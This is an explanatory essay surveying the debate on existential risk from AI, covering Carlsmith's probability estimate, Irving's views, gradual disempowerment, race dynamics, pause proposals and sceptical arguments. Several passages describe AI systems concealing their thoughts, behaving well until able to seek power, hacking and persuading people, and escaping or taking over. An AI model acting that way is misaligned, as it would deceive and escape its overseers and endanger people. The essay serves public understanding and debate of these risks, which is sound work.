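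The alignment researcher Paul Christiano accuses Yudkowsky of confusing the claim that people must get alignment right on the first critical try with the claim that they can't learn anything from experiments before then. In a passage quoted in a comment on Yudkowsky's essay, Christiano expects to "learn a lot about alignment from experiments and trial and error". Yudkowsky denies believing the second claim. He writes that earlier probes helped Mars Observer get as far as it did, but not far enough.

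People still disagree about how much of what developers learn from weak systems will hold for much stronger ones, and analogies can't settle that. Yudkowsky acknowledges that most space probes succeed, but he attributes this to engineers knowing precisely why a probe should work. He compares AI developers to medieval alchemists, who had many working recipes but didn't know what was going on inside them. His argument therefore depends on developers understanding their systems poorly, as well as on their having only one chance to succeed. If researchers learned to read a model's goals reliably from its internal workings, the danger would fall considerably, even though a serious failure would still be irreversible.

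Some people hope that several superintelligences would keep each other in check, so that one could fail without disaster. Yudkowsky responds that this plan would still have to work on the first try, because it doesn't provide a second one. He also expects that such systems would gain more by making a deal with each other than by protecting people.

### Carlsmith's six premises

Joseph Carlsmith wrote his report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. He found the risk disturbingly large but did not consider catastrophe the default outcome. He divided the argument into steps partly so that people could discuss them separately.

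The report concerns AI systems with three properties. They outperform the best people at some tasks that bring power, such as science, engineering or persuasion. They make plans and carry them out. Their plans also reflect a realistic understanding of what they could achieve by gaining power over people. A system could have all three properties and still be worse than people at many things, so the argument applies to systems with uneven abilities as well as to a superintelligence. It also doesn't depend on an intelligence explosion.

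Each probability in the table assumes that the earlier premises are true.

| Premise (by 2070) | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would, but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
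| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways, causing, say, over $1 trillion in damage | 65% | 14% |
| 5. This grows until almost all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The calculation is 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051, or about 5%. Carlsmith called the estimate "highly-unstable", and by May 2022 he had raised it to more than 10%.

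Carlsmith differs most clearly from MIRI on premise 5. He thinks it plausible that AI systems will steal money or seize infrastructure well before any of them could defeat humanity, and that people will stop them. Companies might then recall products, and governments might pass laws or sign treaties, much as some countries cut back on nuclear power after nuclear accidents. He also doubts that greater intelligence automatically brings control, since chimpanzees are much smarter than mice but have never controlled the fate of mice.

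He sees several ways correction could fail. AI could improve too fast for people to gain experience with small failures. Safe systems could be so much more expensive or less capable that cautious developers lose out to reckless ones. Misaligned systems could behave well for years after deployment and seek power only when circumstances favoured them.

The estimate depends heavily on the inputs. Raising premises 3 and 5 from 40% to 80% each brings it to 21%, and lowering both to 10% brings it to 0.3%. AI progress up to late 2026 is mainly evidence about premises 1 and 2. Someone who now gives each of those 95%, and otherwise keeps Carlsmith's original figures, gets 8.9%. Even large advances in capability need not change the estimate dramatically, because most of the doubt was about alignment and people's ability to correct mistakes.

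A common objection is that multiplying the probabilities of many premises biases the result downward. People rarely give more than 90% to any claim about the distant future. Ten premises at 90% each give a total of only 35%, and twenty give 12%, so a writer can make almost any prediction look unlikely by dividing it finely enough. People also forget to assume the earlier premises when they estimate the later ones. An estimate for premise 5, for example, should assume that AI has already done a trillion dollars of damage and that the first safeguards have therefore failed. Carlsmith acknowledges that extra premises push the result down. His total also covers only one route to catastrophe, so it is a lower bound on the danger from AI as a whole.

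A sceptic can make the opposite objection, that the estimate is too high. People are also reluctant to give very low probabilities, and six steps at 40% still give 0.4%, so middling guesses would never produce one in a million even if that were the right answer. The list may also leave out things that have to go wrong, such as misaligned systems cooperating with each other instead of competing. A detailed story often seems more probable than it is, because each step sounds reasonable once the listener has accepted the one before. Both biases are real, and the arithmetic can't be used to tell which is larger. It is more useful for finding where two people disagree than for deciding how worried either should be.

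### Irving's 50%

Geoffrey Irving is chief scientist of Resolution, a new research non-profit. He previously held the same position at the UK AI Security Institute, the British government's AI testing body, after working at OpenAI and DeepMind. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (TIME, 3 October 2026), Irving writes that there is "about a 50% chance we all die" because of smarter-than-human AI. He thinks that what people do over the next two to ten years will determine the outcome.

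According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarised the essay, Irving thinks an AI would need just four types of skill to kill everyone:

- hacking, to take over computers and move between them
- persuasion, to get people to act on its behalf
- concealing its thoughts from people, which he says is increasingly common in the most capable models
- planning and coordination among many agents, to make them more effective together

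He adds that companies deliberately train AI systems in very similar skills. The Hugging Face incident suggests that AI is already well advanced in hacking. But the list covers what a system could do, and a high estimate of the risk also requires a reason to expect that it would try to do it.

Irving considers superintelligence a threat mostly because nobody has shown that it isn't. In an interview that Reed (2026) recorded for the 80,000 Hours Podcast in June, he treated the companies' alignment plans as plausible but saw little evidence that they would scale to superintelligence. He expects a "phase shift" as models move beyond human intelligence, so success with current models might not carry over. Yudkowsky has a similar worry, but Irving's conclusion is much less confident.

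Uncertainty alone doesn't make the odds even. Bensinger and colleagues give the example of a lottery ticket, whose owner doesn't know whether it will win but would be foolish to put the chance at 50%. Irving says he isn't claiming precision, and his practical point would hold whether the true risk is 50% or 10%. He expects the fundamental disagreements about AI to last until it is too late to change course. If he is right, a government that waits for experts to agree will act too late.

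### Losing control without a takeover

The arguments so far mostly concern AI that does something its developers never intended. But people could also lose control through what researchers call gradual disempowerment, even if every system did exactly what its owner asked.

Institutions serve people partly because they need them. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. If AI did most of this work, institutions could manage without most people. People would then lose much of their bargaining power, because threatening to strike, for example, only works when an employer needs human staff.

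Suppose a retailer lets AI set its prices, then choose its suppliers, then decide which shops to close. Each change saves money, and managers who insist on understanding every decision fall behind rivals who don't. After ten years, nobody at the company could make these decisions without AI. If the same thing happened in banks, newspapers, ministries and armies, people might still own shares and vote, but they would depend on AI to tell them what companies and governments were doing, and on other AI to carry out any instructions to change course.

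In Merion West's interview *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab?*, the AI researcher David Krueger describes a future in which AI increasingly scripts people's lives to suit companies and governments. He also thinks competition could produce a world that isn't in anyone's interest, where everyone keeps working to produce more because their competitors do, although many would be happier spending the time with their families.

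People who reject MIRI's premises can still take gradual disempowerment seriously, because it doesn't require a system with hidden goals or a decisive advantage in a conflict. It is an existential risk only if people can't reverse it, which is the hardest part to establish. Voters who noticed what was happening could tax AI companies heavily or require that humans, rather than AI, make certain decisions. But doing so would take political influence, which they would be losing. A slow decline gives people longer to react, but it might never produce a crisis alarming enough to make them act.

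### How a race would add to the danger

In the retailer example, competition pushes managers to give up control. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) make a similar argument about the United States and China in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*. They warn that a country racing to build AGI could be overtaken by its rival, set off a war, or lose control of the AI.

The danger of war comes largely from uncertainty. Governments can count planes and missiles, but not AI capability, so two rivals might each believe they would win. One might also fear that the other's AI could soon find its submarines or stop all its missiles, which would make its nuclear deterrent useless. The political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures could defeat such systems, even ones designed by a superintelligence. But a government that feared these systems might still be quick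 to attack in a crisis. AI also speeds up warfare and leaves less time for decisions, so a weaker nuclear power might be tempted to automate its launches with a system like the Soviet "dead hand".

A race would make losing control more likely because it rewards developers for skimping on safety. Suppose two developers are each building a superintelligence, and each has a 10% chance of losing control if it rushes and a 2% chance if it takes an extra year. The chance that at least one loses control is 19% if both rush, about 12% if only one waits, and about 4% if both wait. Both would be safer if they agreed to wait, but neither wants to wait alone because it would probably lose the race.

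Caution by one side still removes part of the danger in this example, and Rendall and colleagues recommend that the United States improve safety both on its own and through cooperation. A government that believes the winner of the race will dominate the world has a strong reason to hurry, but their argument weakens that reason, because a winner that can't control its own system won't dominate the world.

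Rendall and colleagues see no sign yet that China is determined to race to superintelligence. In the United States, by contrast, a government commission called in 2024 for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. If they are right about China, American policy could provoke the race it is meant to win. If they are wrong, unilateral restraint would have greater downsides, but uncontrolled AI would be no safer for whoever built it first.

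### Prohibition, pause or safeguards

Even a low estimate of the risk can justify considerable effort. Right after receiving a Fields Medal in 2026, the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman announced that he would give up mathematical research to work on AI safety, and he has since set up an institute for mathematicians who want to help. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) explains that he joined its advisory panel without sharing Tsimerman's level of concern, because he didn't know how worried he should be. He points out that if mathematicians could reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, for example from 5% to 4.9%, the expected number of lives saved would be over eight million. It is hard to know, though, whether any piece of research achieves such a reduction. Tsimerman believes that an international treaty to slow AI would probably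 do far more.

How long a slowdown should last depends on how long alignment will take. MIRI thinks it could easily take several generations of researchers. It also thinks more money wouldn't solve the problem quickly, because too few experts could tell a good solution from a fatal one. It therefore wants an effective worldwide ban on developing superintelligence until someone can build it safely. A ban covering only the United States and a few allies would not be enough, because MIRI expects a superintelligence to be equally deadly whoever builds it.

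As a step toward a ban, Bensinger and colleagues want governments to create an "off switch" for frontier AI. Governments would identify who is developing it, track the chips it requires, restrict the work to a limited number of monitored sites, and agree in advance on who could order a shutdown and how. They could also use these arrangements in smaller emergencies, such as AI agents flooding the internet with traffic, so people who reject MIRI's forecast might still support the plan. The switch would prevent extinction only if it covered every serious project and governments used it in time.

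Irving wants a pause in AI development now, while Amodei and OpenAI's leaders prefer to keep building with safeguards. Amodei's hopes for an extra year or two of alignment work make sense if researchers can learn most of what they need to know about much stronger models by studying current ones. If MIRI is right that they can't, a delay of that length would mainly postpone the disaster.

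## The case against treating it as an existential threat

People who propose prohibitions, pauses or extra years of alignment work assume that superintelligence is the danger to plan for. Critics reject that assumption for very different reasons. Some expect AI to spread too slowly to escape human control. Yann LeCun expects engineers to fix each generation's faults before the next one arrives. Others think the warnings are harmful, however capable AI becomes.

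### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025) that AI is a tool, that people can stay in control of it without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs, and that its largest effects will take decades. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so they don't use "normal" to mean minor.

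They expect decades because an invention has little effect until someone turns it into a product, people learn to use it, and organisations adapt to it. Narayanan's slide presentation, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, gives each of these stages a separate measure of progress and separate obstacles. The table adds the comparison with electricity from Narayanan's 2026 keynote to machine learning researchers, *What will be left for us to work on?*

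| Stage | Electricity | AI in software | Measure of progress | Obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | Principles of electromagnetism | Language models | Benchmarks | Researchers crowd around popular ideas |
| Products | Electrical appliances | AI code editors | Trials with working professionals | Products are less reliable than benchmark scores suggest |
| Early adoption | Generators in place of steam engines | Individuals make simple apps | Surveys | Learning takes time, and mistakes can be dangerous |
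| Adaptation | Factories with a new layout | Software tailored to each person or team | Economic statistics | Organisations, laws and habits change slowly |

Factory owners who replaced a steam engine with an electric generator gained little. The gains came when they realised that electricity could deliver power wherever a machine needed it, which let them arrange the whole building around the production line. The whole process, which also required hiring and training workers differently, took about forty years.

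Safety concerns slow adoption further. Narayanan and Kapoor looked at about 50 uses of software that predicts people's behaviour, such as whether they will commit a crime, to make decisions about them. Most still relied on statistical methods that were decades old. More complex models can fail in ways that testing misses. A tool from the company Epic for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, did well in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so its test results partly reflected diagnoses that doctors had made.

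Narayanan and Kapoor think AI's dangers come mainly from its use, not its development, so the pace of adoption matters for existential risk. Organisations don't give a system important decisions until it has handled less important ones. If someone told a robot to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible and it stole them, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone let it run a factory. The owners would also have ordinary engineering controls, such as audits, automatic cut-outs and limits on what the system can access.

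### What happened when programmers adopted AI

People have taken up AI very quickly. OpenAI alone reported 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026. But the number of users is a poor measure of how much they use it. In a survey that Narayanan and Kapoor cite, 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, yet it accounted for only 0.5–3.5% of working hours.

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) measured what heavier use of AI tools produced among more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and collaborate on code. The tools ranged from autocomplete to agents that work on their own. The researchers matched each developer who adopted a tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, because many apparent non-users in the same year might have been using AI privately.

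Developers who adopted all the tools wrote about 17 times as many lines of code. They made 180% more commits (saved sets of changes) and worked on 50% more projects, but published only 30% more releases. Demirer and colleagues also found that developers were launching somewhat more apps than before on four marketplaces for apps and other software, but total use of new apps in their first three months had not risen.

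The likely explanation is that people still had to review the code and prepare it for release. Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. In a simplified version of their model, A is AI's contribution, H is the human contribution, and the two have equal weight:

Y = (½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

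If A and H both start at 1, output Y is also 1. Doubling A raises Y to 1.21. Making A infinitely large raises Y only to 1.26, because H, the human contribution, hasn't changed.

These results are good evidence for Narayanan and Kapoor's account of the economy so far. But they predate the stronger models of autumn 2026 and leave out software that companies write for their own use. The limit of 1.26 also applies only while people do the rest of the work. If AI also took over reviewing and releasing code, H would grow too and the limit would disappear.

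In his July keynote, Narayanan argued that unreliability was a major obstacle to handing work over to AI. Over roughly two years, the accuracy of leading models had risen sharply on the benchmarks his team used, but their reliability had improved by only five or ten percentage points. If an agent with 70% accuracy completed the same 70% of tasks every time, a company could safely give it those tasks. But if it failed unpredictably, someone would have to check all its work.

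Narayanan said the framework holds "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, for example through recursive self-improvement. Two months later Dario Amodei warned that this process was already speeding up the field. Narayanan doubts that even full recursive self-improvement would quickly transform the economy, because drug trials, for instance, would still take years.

### Slow adoption and fast danger

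In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, the Substack writer oliviahelens accepts that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong about whether the labour market will be unrecognisable by 2035. But slow adoption is evidence about institutions, not about AI itself, which could take decades to spread and still be unlike any earlier technology.

The Hugging Face incident is a more direct problem for the normal-technology view, because OpenAI was still testing the agents. No customer had adopted them and no organisation had rearranged its work around them, so the obstacles in the table didn't apply. OpenAI then paused work on its most capable models, much as the owners of the thieving robot would have done, which fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view better.

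They also leave military AI out of their analysis because it involves classified systems and different pressures. That is a large omission from an argument about catastrophe, since armed forces have powerful weapons and fear of a rival could lead them to deploy a system before testing it properly.

Narayanan and Kapoor made two testable predictions. They expect that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. oliviahelens thinks both predictions are already failing. Language models have overtaken the median member of the public at forecasting, and in a 2025 experiment GPT-4 won most of its debates against people when it had personal information about its opponents. Neither result contradicts the predictions yet. The forecasting prediction concerns trained people, who were still ahead of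 the models, and people who change their minds in a debate aren't acting against their own interests.

### Resilience or restricted access

Slow adoption also offers little protection against people who misuse AI. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, the journalist Derek Thompson (2026) concluded that AI's effects on jobs were normal but its risks were not. Replying in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Narayanan and Kapoor agreed that an attacker doesn't have to wait for an organisation to adapt. Their case for safety from misuse therefore depends on whether AI helps defenders more than attackers, and on how well societies can withstand attacks.

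One response would be to restrict who can get powerful AI, for example by licensing it or forbidding companies to publish their models' parameters. Narayanan and Kapoor call this nonproliferation, after the treaty on nuclear weapons, and think it would work much less well for AI. A bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain, but the methods for building AI are widely known. Freely available models are only months behind the best ones, so restrictions would delay access by a few months at most. They would also leave people dependent on a few models, so a single flaw could affect everyone. Computer worms spread widely in the 2000s partly because so many machines ran Windows.

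Narayanan and Kapoor would rather invest in resilience, a society's capacity to absorb harm and recover from it. Governments could pay experts to find weaknesses in hospitals and power grids before criminals do, and could require companies that make synthetic DNA to screen orders for dangerous sequences. Many of these measures would help even if the attacker didn't use AI.

Their main precedent is software that searches other programs for security flaws. It has been "superhuman" for years, in that it finds flaws on a scale no person could match. Anyone could download it, but defenders benefited most because they had better access to their own systems. The early internet is a less comforting precedent, since teenagers could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines before defences improved.

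In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge the plan's main weakness, which is that resilience requires many agencies to pass laws, spend money and share information, and the US government has done little of this. A few months' delay could therefore be worth more than they suggest, if hospitals used the time to repair their systems.

Resilience measures such as open models and wide access help defenders if AI is a normal technology, but Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that these measures could also make a superintelligence harder to control. They would proceed cautiously and change course if AI developed differently from how they expect. That is reasonable as long as the first signs that they are wrong come early enough to act on.

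### LeCun's case for gradual correction

LeCun's argument also assumes that people will correct mistakes in time. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) uses language models to break interviews from the Lex Fridman podcast into their premises. In its paraphrase, LeCun argues that superintelligence will emerge gradually, so safety measures can keep pace, and that new methods will spread through the industry too quickly for anyone to keep a decisive lead. He also argues that every past breakthrough has led to countermeasures, and that this contest continues as long as the technology does. LeCun also thinks designed machines would have no drive to dominate, but his argument about correcting mistakes doesn't depend on that.

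He expects people to have AI assistants at least as smart as any AI that tries to manipulate them. Suppose a hostile system tries to persuade a hospital's finance director to pay a false invoice. The director's assistant would receive the message first and block it, as a spam filter blocks junk mail. The attacker might then find a better approach, but the assistant would improve too.

This defence works only if ordinary people have AI as good as the attacker's. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof came from an internal model stronger than the one it had just released, so the best AI isn't always available to the public. Millions of assistants built on the same model might also share a weakness, just as computers running Windows did.

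The aftermath of the Hugging Face incident is some evidence for LeCun's view, since work stopped while the damage was still small. But faster AI research would leave less time for such corrections.

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who works on AI safety, gave the best-known reply in another interview that Koçak and colleagues analysed. He said that people can recover from mistakes in cybersecurity but, as MIRI also argues, not from an existential catastrophe.

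If an assistant blocks 99.9% of attacks, the chance that at least one of 1,000 independent attacks gets through is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. A 99.9% block rate is excellent for a spam filter, because an occasional junk message does little harm, but it would be far too low if a single successful attack could permanently end human control.

The history of countermeasures is also weaker evidence than it looks. Anyone looking back will find that humanity survived every earlier technology, because otherwise nobody would be alive to look back. They would find this whether people had been careful or lucky.

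LeCun can still argue that no single success would be so decisive, because many well-behaved AI systems would contain a dangerous one before it took over. Whether they could depends on how large the first serious failure is, and we can't infer that from spam filters or past technologies.

Yampolskiy goes further and compares permanent control of a superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine. He thinks control would require the most complex software ever written to run without bugs for a hundred years or more. Mathematical checks on software can never give complete certainty, especially about a system that rewrites itself and could store some of its code elsewhere.

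Probably nobody can guarantee permanent safety, but that doesn't make disaster likely. If the risk of an unrecoverable failure were 1% a year, humanity would have about a 37% chance of getting through a century. If it were 0.01% a year, the chance would be 99%. Safety isn't guaranteed in either case, but the two levels of risk would justify very different policies.

### Does talk of extinction do harm?

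Some critics focus on who benefits from predictions of disaster rather than on how AI might fail. *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, a December 2025 essay by O'Sullivan, argues that the loudest warnings come from the people building the technology. He says AI executives present themselves as humanity's reluctant guardians, which attracts enormous investment and makes ordinary regulation look trivial. Meanwhile, superintelligence, which doesn't exist, gets more attention than warehouse workers whose every movement is controlled by an algorithm.

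O'Sullivan's best example is OpenAI's failed attempt to remove Sam Altman in November 2023. The board dismissed him over concerns about his candour, but staff threatened to leave, Microsoft offered to hire them, and Altman soon returned. O'Sullivan concludes that companies drop their talk of saving humanity when it conflicts with their commercial interests. In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, El Louadi (2025) also treats the existential-risk argument mainly as ideology, but the paper's description of current models as narrow is out of date.

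An AI executive may profit from fear of superintelligence, but that doesn't show that superintelligence is safe. It is a good reason to give less weight to the executive's warnings and more to arguments that outsiders can check.

The commercial explanation also fits some people much better than others. MIRI wants a worldwide ban on developing superintelligence, which would stop the companies' most ambitious work. *AI going rogue?* (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, 2026) says the Center for AI Safety helped draft a California bill that would have made AI companies liable for harm and required them to test their models. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay says some of the bill's opponents were self-interested companies. Sceptics can have a financial interest too. Marc Andreessen, who dismisses the risk of extinction, is a venture capitalist whose firm invests in AI.

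### Can anyone test the claim?

Andreessen raised a separate objection in his 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*, asking what evidence could falsify the claim that AI might kill everyone. After reviewing 81 peer-reviewed papers, Bareis and colleagues similarly concluded that nobody can prove or disprove such futures, only judge how plausible they are. Hardly any of the papers discussed the chips, money and politics on which an uncontrollable AI would depend. One exception was the work of the philosopher David Thorstad, who writes about limits to growth in AI. Bareis and colleagues also thought that numerical estimates made many of the predictions seem more objective than they were.

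These criticisms apply better to the papers than to the whole case for existential risk. Bareis and colleagues left out books and blogs, where by their own account much of the debate takes place. They also criticise authors who assume that AI will become conscious, but the main arguments for existential risk don't depend on that assumption.

Narayanan and Kapoor are more hopeful that evidence can help. In early 2025, astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting Earth in 2032, until further measurements settled the question. The asteroid was already either on course to hit or not, and astronomers didn't yet know which. Narayanan and Kapoor think catastrophic misalignment is similar, because the true risk may be zero and research could help show whether it is. They contrast it with nuclear war, where the risk depends on events that haven't happened yet. AI risk seems to be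 a mixture of the two. Researchers can study whether a training method produces dangerous goals, but they can't measure what companies and governments will decide to do with the result.

So research could show that parts of the case for existential risk are false, including MIRI's premise about training and goals. The objection is strongest against how MIRI treats evidence from today's models. MIRI regards bad behaviour as a warning but isn't reassured by good behaviour. That position is coherent and could be correct, but it leaves very few observations that could count against the theory before someone builds a superintelligence.

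### Does it crowd out present harms?

Bareis and colleagues argue that public attention is limited, so focusing on one possible future takes attention away from other futures and present problems. O'Sullivan looks for this effect in legislation. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI mentioned discrimination and workers' rights, but imposed its strongest duties on developers of the largest models. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, so it can't explain any neglect of those problems since then. O'Sullivan also grants that the European Union's AI Act tries to regulate present harms, alongside its rules on larger risks. One law can evidently address both, though nobody knows what the Act would have contained without the talk of catastrophe.

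*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025) provides more direct evidence about public opinion. In three survey experiments with more than 10,000 people, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi showed participants headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its immediate harms or its benefits. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which remained their greater concern.

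That is good evidence against the idea that readers have a fixed supply of worry. It is much less relevant to research budgets, which are limited, as Brookings emphasises. O'Sullivan points out that donors from effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good through careful calculation, have put large sums into AI safety, and that young researchers choose fields that have funding. A researcher who spends five years on superintelligence isn't spending them on research into workplace surveillance. It is less clear that the donors' money would otherwise have gone to such research, since many of them chose AI safety because they feared extinction.

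## Where the two sides' reasoning parts, and what experts estimate

Two studies suggest that sceptics and worried researchers disagree mainly about what will happen. Each side often suspects the other of caring about the wrong things or ignoring the evidence, but both mostly accept the same current facts and agree that extinction would be terrible. Because they disagree about the future, their dispute is hard to settle and their probability estimates are hard to check.

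### What podcast guests disagree about

Koçak and colleagues analyzed the premises behind arguments about AI in the first 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, released between 2018 and March 2026, leaving out two they couldn't obtain. Two language models separately listed each guest's conclusions about AI and the premises behind them, including premises the guest seemed to rely on but never stated. A third model compared the two lists and produced a final version.

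The result included 209 conclusions about existential risk, of which 87 were optimistic, 106 pessimistic and 16 neutral. Koçak and colleagues paired every optimistic conclusion with every pessimistic one, excluding 40 pairs in which both came from the same person, which left 9,182 pairs. The models classified the two conclusions as incompatible in 7,526 of these pairs. They then searched for the premises that clashed, and separated "root" disagreements from those that would disappear if the speakers settled another one.

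The two percentage columns below would match if people were equally likely to disagree about every kind of premise. The figures for definitions are 100% minus the total for the other four kinds.

| Kind of premise | Example | Share of premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal claim | People can use good AI systems against rogue ones (Yann LeCun) | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecast | Superintelligence will emerge gradually (LeCun) | 10.7% | 25.7% |
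| Current or past fact | Countermeasures follow every technological breakthrough (LeCun) | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Value judgement | Extraordinary claims require extraordinary proof (Marc Andreessen) | 16.6% | 11.1% |
| Definition | Claims that nobody can test are speculation, not science (Andreessen) | about 5.5% | about 4% |

The low figure for facts is partly to be expected, since people trying to persuade an audience tend to start from facts it already accepts. The figure for forecasts is more informative, because forecasts make up only a tenth of the premises but a quarter of the root disagreements.

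Value judgements also account for a smaller share of disputes than of premises, and some of those disputes are about standards of evidence rather than morality, as Andreessen's example shows. The method can detect moral disagreement. In a smaller set of arguments about AI companions, people disagreed much more about values, such as whether comfort from a machine is worth as much as comfort from a friend.

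But two people can agree that extinction is terrible and still disagree about how much risk of it is acceptable in exchange for, say, faster cures for disease. That disagreement is about values, and an interview about whether AI is dangerous may never cover it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, makes a similar point about officials and investors, who may accept the same forecasts and choose different policies. So values may matter more in decisions about AI than in arguments about what AI will do.

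The study is also limited to one podcast, whose host chose the guests, and to the reasons people gave in public. Language models did nearly all the coding. Two doctoral students accepted 196 of 200 extracted arguments without reservation, but they worked from summaries that models had written and did not check the later step of deciding which premises clashed.

### LeCun against Yampolskiy

One of the pairs consists of LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy. The models found seven clashes between their arguments and classed three as roots:

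1. Will AI improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep pace? LeCun expects systems as smart as a cat first, with engineers adding guardrails at each stage. Yampolskiy expects systems that keep improving until they can modify themselves.
2. Could good AI systems stop rogue ones before the damage was irreversible? LeCun thinks so, because many developers will be building AI at the same time.
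3. Does the history of countermeasures apply to a catastrophe that people couldn't recover from?

The other four disagreements all depend on the question about gradual improvement. One is over which comparison fits. LeCun compares AI to the turbojet, which engineers made safe by refining designs over decades, without starting from a general theory of safety. Yampolskiy's comparison is the perpetual motion machine. If both men knew that engineers would have decades to refine AI before a failure could be fatal, they would have much less reason to disagree about the turbojet comparison.

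The models' list has minor flaws. The second and third questions both contrast LeCun's view with Yampolskiy's claim that there is no second chance, so they could be a single question about whether people could recover from the first serious failure. The premises under the first question don't strictly contradict each other, because AI could improve gradually and still end up modifying itself. The two men really disagree about whether gradual improvement would leave enough time. A reader can easily make such corrections to one pair, but there are thousands of pairs, so the percentages in the table are best treated as approximate.

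Koçak and colleagues describe the main division among all the guests as "design versus emergence". The most common pessimistic argument, made by 12 speakers, was that a misaligned superintelligence would pursue goals that leave no place for people. Optimists most often answered that there is no credible route to superintelligence any time soon, or that AI lacks dangerous drives because it is designed by engineers rather than shaped by evolution.

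### When opponents argue for months

The Forecasting Research Institute organised an adversarial collaboration on AI risk, in which people who disagreed worked together to find out why. Josh Rosenberg, Ezra Karger and colleagues described it in the journal *Risk Analysis* in 2025. According to Koçak and colleagues, small groups of opposing experts spent months in structured discussion and hardly converged. That study also traced the disagreement mainly to forecasts, causal models and ideas about intelligence and control, rather than to moral conflict.

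This helps with one weakness of the podcast study, since people who argue for months have many chances to reveal values they had left unstated. The lack of convergence is discouraging, but it makes sense if the disagreement is mostly about the future, because even two people who understand each other perfectly can't find out today which of them is right about 2040.

### What surveys have found

AI researchers have disagreed about this risk for more than fifty years. In 1973, Donald Michie reported a poll of 67 British and American computer scientists. About half of those who answered a question about an eventual machine "takeover" called the risk negligible, and most of the others called it substantial.

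Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, recount that poll and report their own from 2012 and 2013. They asked four groups to suppose that machines could do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person, and to estimate the chance of an extremely bad outcome (an "existential catastrophe"). The average answer was 24% among people who had attended conferences on AGI, 8% among the most cited AI authors and 6% among members of a Greek AI association. The AGI attendees gave 72 of the 170 responses, which helped raise the overall average to 18%. Only 31% of the people invited took part.

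The best-known survey is one that the research group AI Impacts ran in 2023 with 2,778 AI researchers. It is out of date, since it predates the general-purpose models that can prove new theorems, but in early 2026 Sarma and colleagues still described it as the most recent large survey of experts. Among the 1,321 researchers who estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", the median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. The mean is much higher because a minority gave very high answers. For example, the answers 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 63% have the same median and mean as the survey.

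Other versions of the question gave somewhat different results. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) cites a mean estimate of 14.4% for extinction within 100 years. According to *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025), between 37.8% and 51.4% of the researchers gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. Someone can therefore make the risk sound alarming by citing that range, or less so by citing the median of 5%.

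The choice of respondents matters even more. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) asked people attending an event at Harvard a similar question, and their average answer before the event was 50.5%. They had chosen to come to a discussion of AI risk, they picked from ranges instead of typing a number, and their question specified that AI development would be unimpeded. They also answered more than two years later, after AI had improved a great deal. The result doesn't show how much each of these differences contributed.

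Users of the forecasting site Metaculus are far less worried. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reports that in March 2026 they put the chance of human extinction or near-extinction by 2100 at 5%, with AI responsible for about three of the five percentage points.

Unfamiliarity with AI safety may explain some of the disagreement. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, found that AI experts fell into two camps and that many had limited exposure to the core ideas of AI safety. But people who already worry are also more likely to read about AI safety. A survey taken at one time can't show whether the worry or the reading came first, so it can't show whether sceptics would worry if they read more.

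### Individual estimates

The researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* quotes his accusation that Anthropic and OpenAI, where he had also worked, were "gambling with our lives". Hall explains in *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight* that the percentage in that headline came from Evan Hubinger, not Coxon. Hubinger, an alignment science lead who still works at Anthropic, wrote that he agreed with Coxon.

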